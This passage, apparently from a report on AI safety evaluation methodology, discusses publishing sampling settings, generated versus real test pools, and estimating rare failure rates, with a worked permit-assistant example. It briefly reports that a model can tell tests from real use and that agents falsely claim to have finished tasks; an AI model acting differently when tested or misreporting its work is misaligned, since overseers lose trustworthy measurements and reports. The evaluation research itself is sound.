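Finally, the tester should publish the settings, because readers cannot interpret a count without them. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compares safety results of zero or nearly zero from several developers. An OpenAI result came from repeated attempts at a single task. Anthropic counted tasks, with 30 attempts at each, and a Gemini report allowed 5 to 30 attempts, depending on the task. Using the number of tasks or attempts from these reports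 as n in the 3/n formula would give bounds that mean different things.

Sampling settings often go unreported in related work too. *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR* (2026) surveyed reinforcement-learning software and 123 technical reports and public recipes. Only 55 entries disclosed the sampling settings used in training. For a generated test, a useful record would include:

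- the generator's version, the prompts and how often each was used
- the temperature, the truncation and the order in which the software applied them
- the filter's rules and pass rates
- the target model's settings and the number of replies per item
- the judge and its known error rates

A tester who worries that developers will train on the items can publish these settings and keep the items private.

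### Anchoring the plain pool in real use

The main objection to this design is that even the plain pool reflects what a generator writes rather than what users do. If the generator has mode collapse, sampling at a temperature of 1 without truncation does not correct it, and neither does a larger pool.

Target models may also be able to tell tests from real use. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify conversations as real or as tests. It labeled at least 98.9 percent of conversations from conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4 percent of real ones. Those tests included exam-style questions and coding tasks with obvious formats, so a well-made generated test set might be harder to spot.

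Samples of real use can address much of the objection. Developers can draw them from their own records, as Williams and colleagues did for OpenAI's models, and outsiders can use public collections such as WildChat. Williams and colleagues had three new models each answer 100,000 WildChat conversations. The resulting failure rates differed from the real ones by a factor of 2.44 on average, which is a good result for conversations from 2023 and 2024. With recent private conversations, the average factor was 1.75.

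Public conversations are a much weaker guide to agents. Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times larger in the six categories most closely tied to agentic work, such as claiming to have finished a task. A permit assistant that looks up records and changes files would be doing this kind of work.

Using real conversations does not guarantee accurate estimates either. The forecast in the OpenAI study that was too low by a factor of 21 was wrong mainly because the test conditions differed from real use. The researchers suspect that such errors came mainly from using a different sampling pipeline from the one that served users. If the conditions had matched perfectly, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

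Statisticians have general methods for correcting a large artificial sample with a small real one. *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (2026) describes several, including prediction-powered inference, which uses a small sample with reliable labels to remove the bias from a larger one with machine-predicted labels. *Valid Inference with Imperfect Synthetic Data* (2025) covers cases where the texts themselves are artificial. These methods are less useful for failures so rare that the real sample contains none, because the sample then provides almost no information for the correction.

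For rare failures, it is often better to use the two sources for different parts of the estimate. The real sample shows how common a situation is, and generated items show how often the target model fails in it. Suppose that 50 of 100,000 real permit requests involve a forged signature, and that the target model fails on 60 of 3,000 generated scenarios about forged signatures:

estimated rate = 0.05% × 2% = 1 in 100,000 requests

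If the generated scenarios are independent and as difficult as the real requests, this estimate has a standard error of about 19 percent of its value. Matching that precision with real requests alone would take about 2.8 million of them.

The weak point is the assumption that generated forgeries are as hard to notice as real ones, since a generator may write easier ones. The tester can check this by sampling 100 replies to each of the 50 real requests. If the average failure rate is far above 2 percent, the generated scenarios are too easy.

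The same approach works for a situation that the real sample lacks. If none of the 100,000 requests involves a bribe, bribes probably occur in fewer than 0.003 percent of requests. If the target model fails on 2 percent of generated bribe scenarios, and these are as difficult as real ones, bribes should cause fewer than about 6 failures in 10 million requests. The real sample alone could rule out only failure rates above 300 in 10 million. But the tester has to think of bribes first, or have a pool wide enough to include them.
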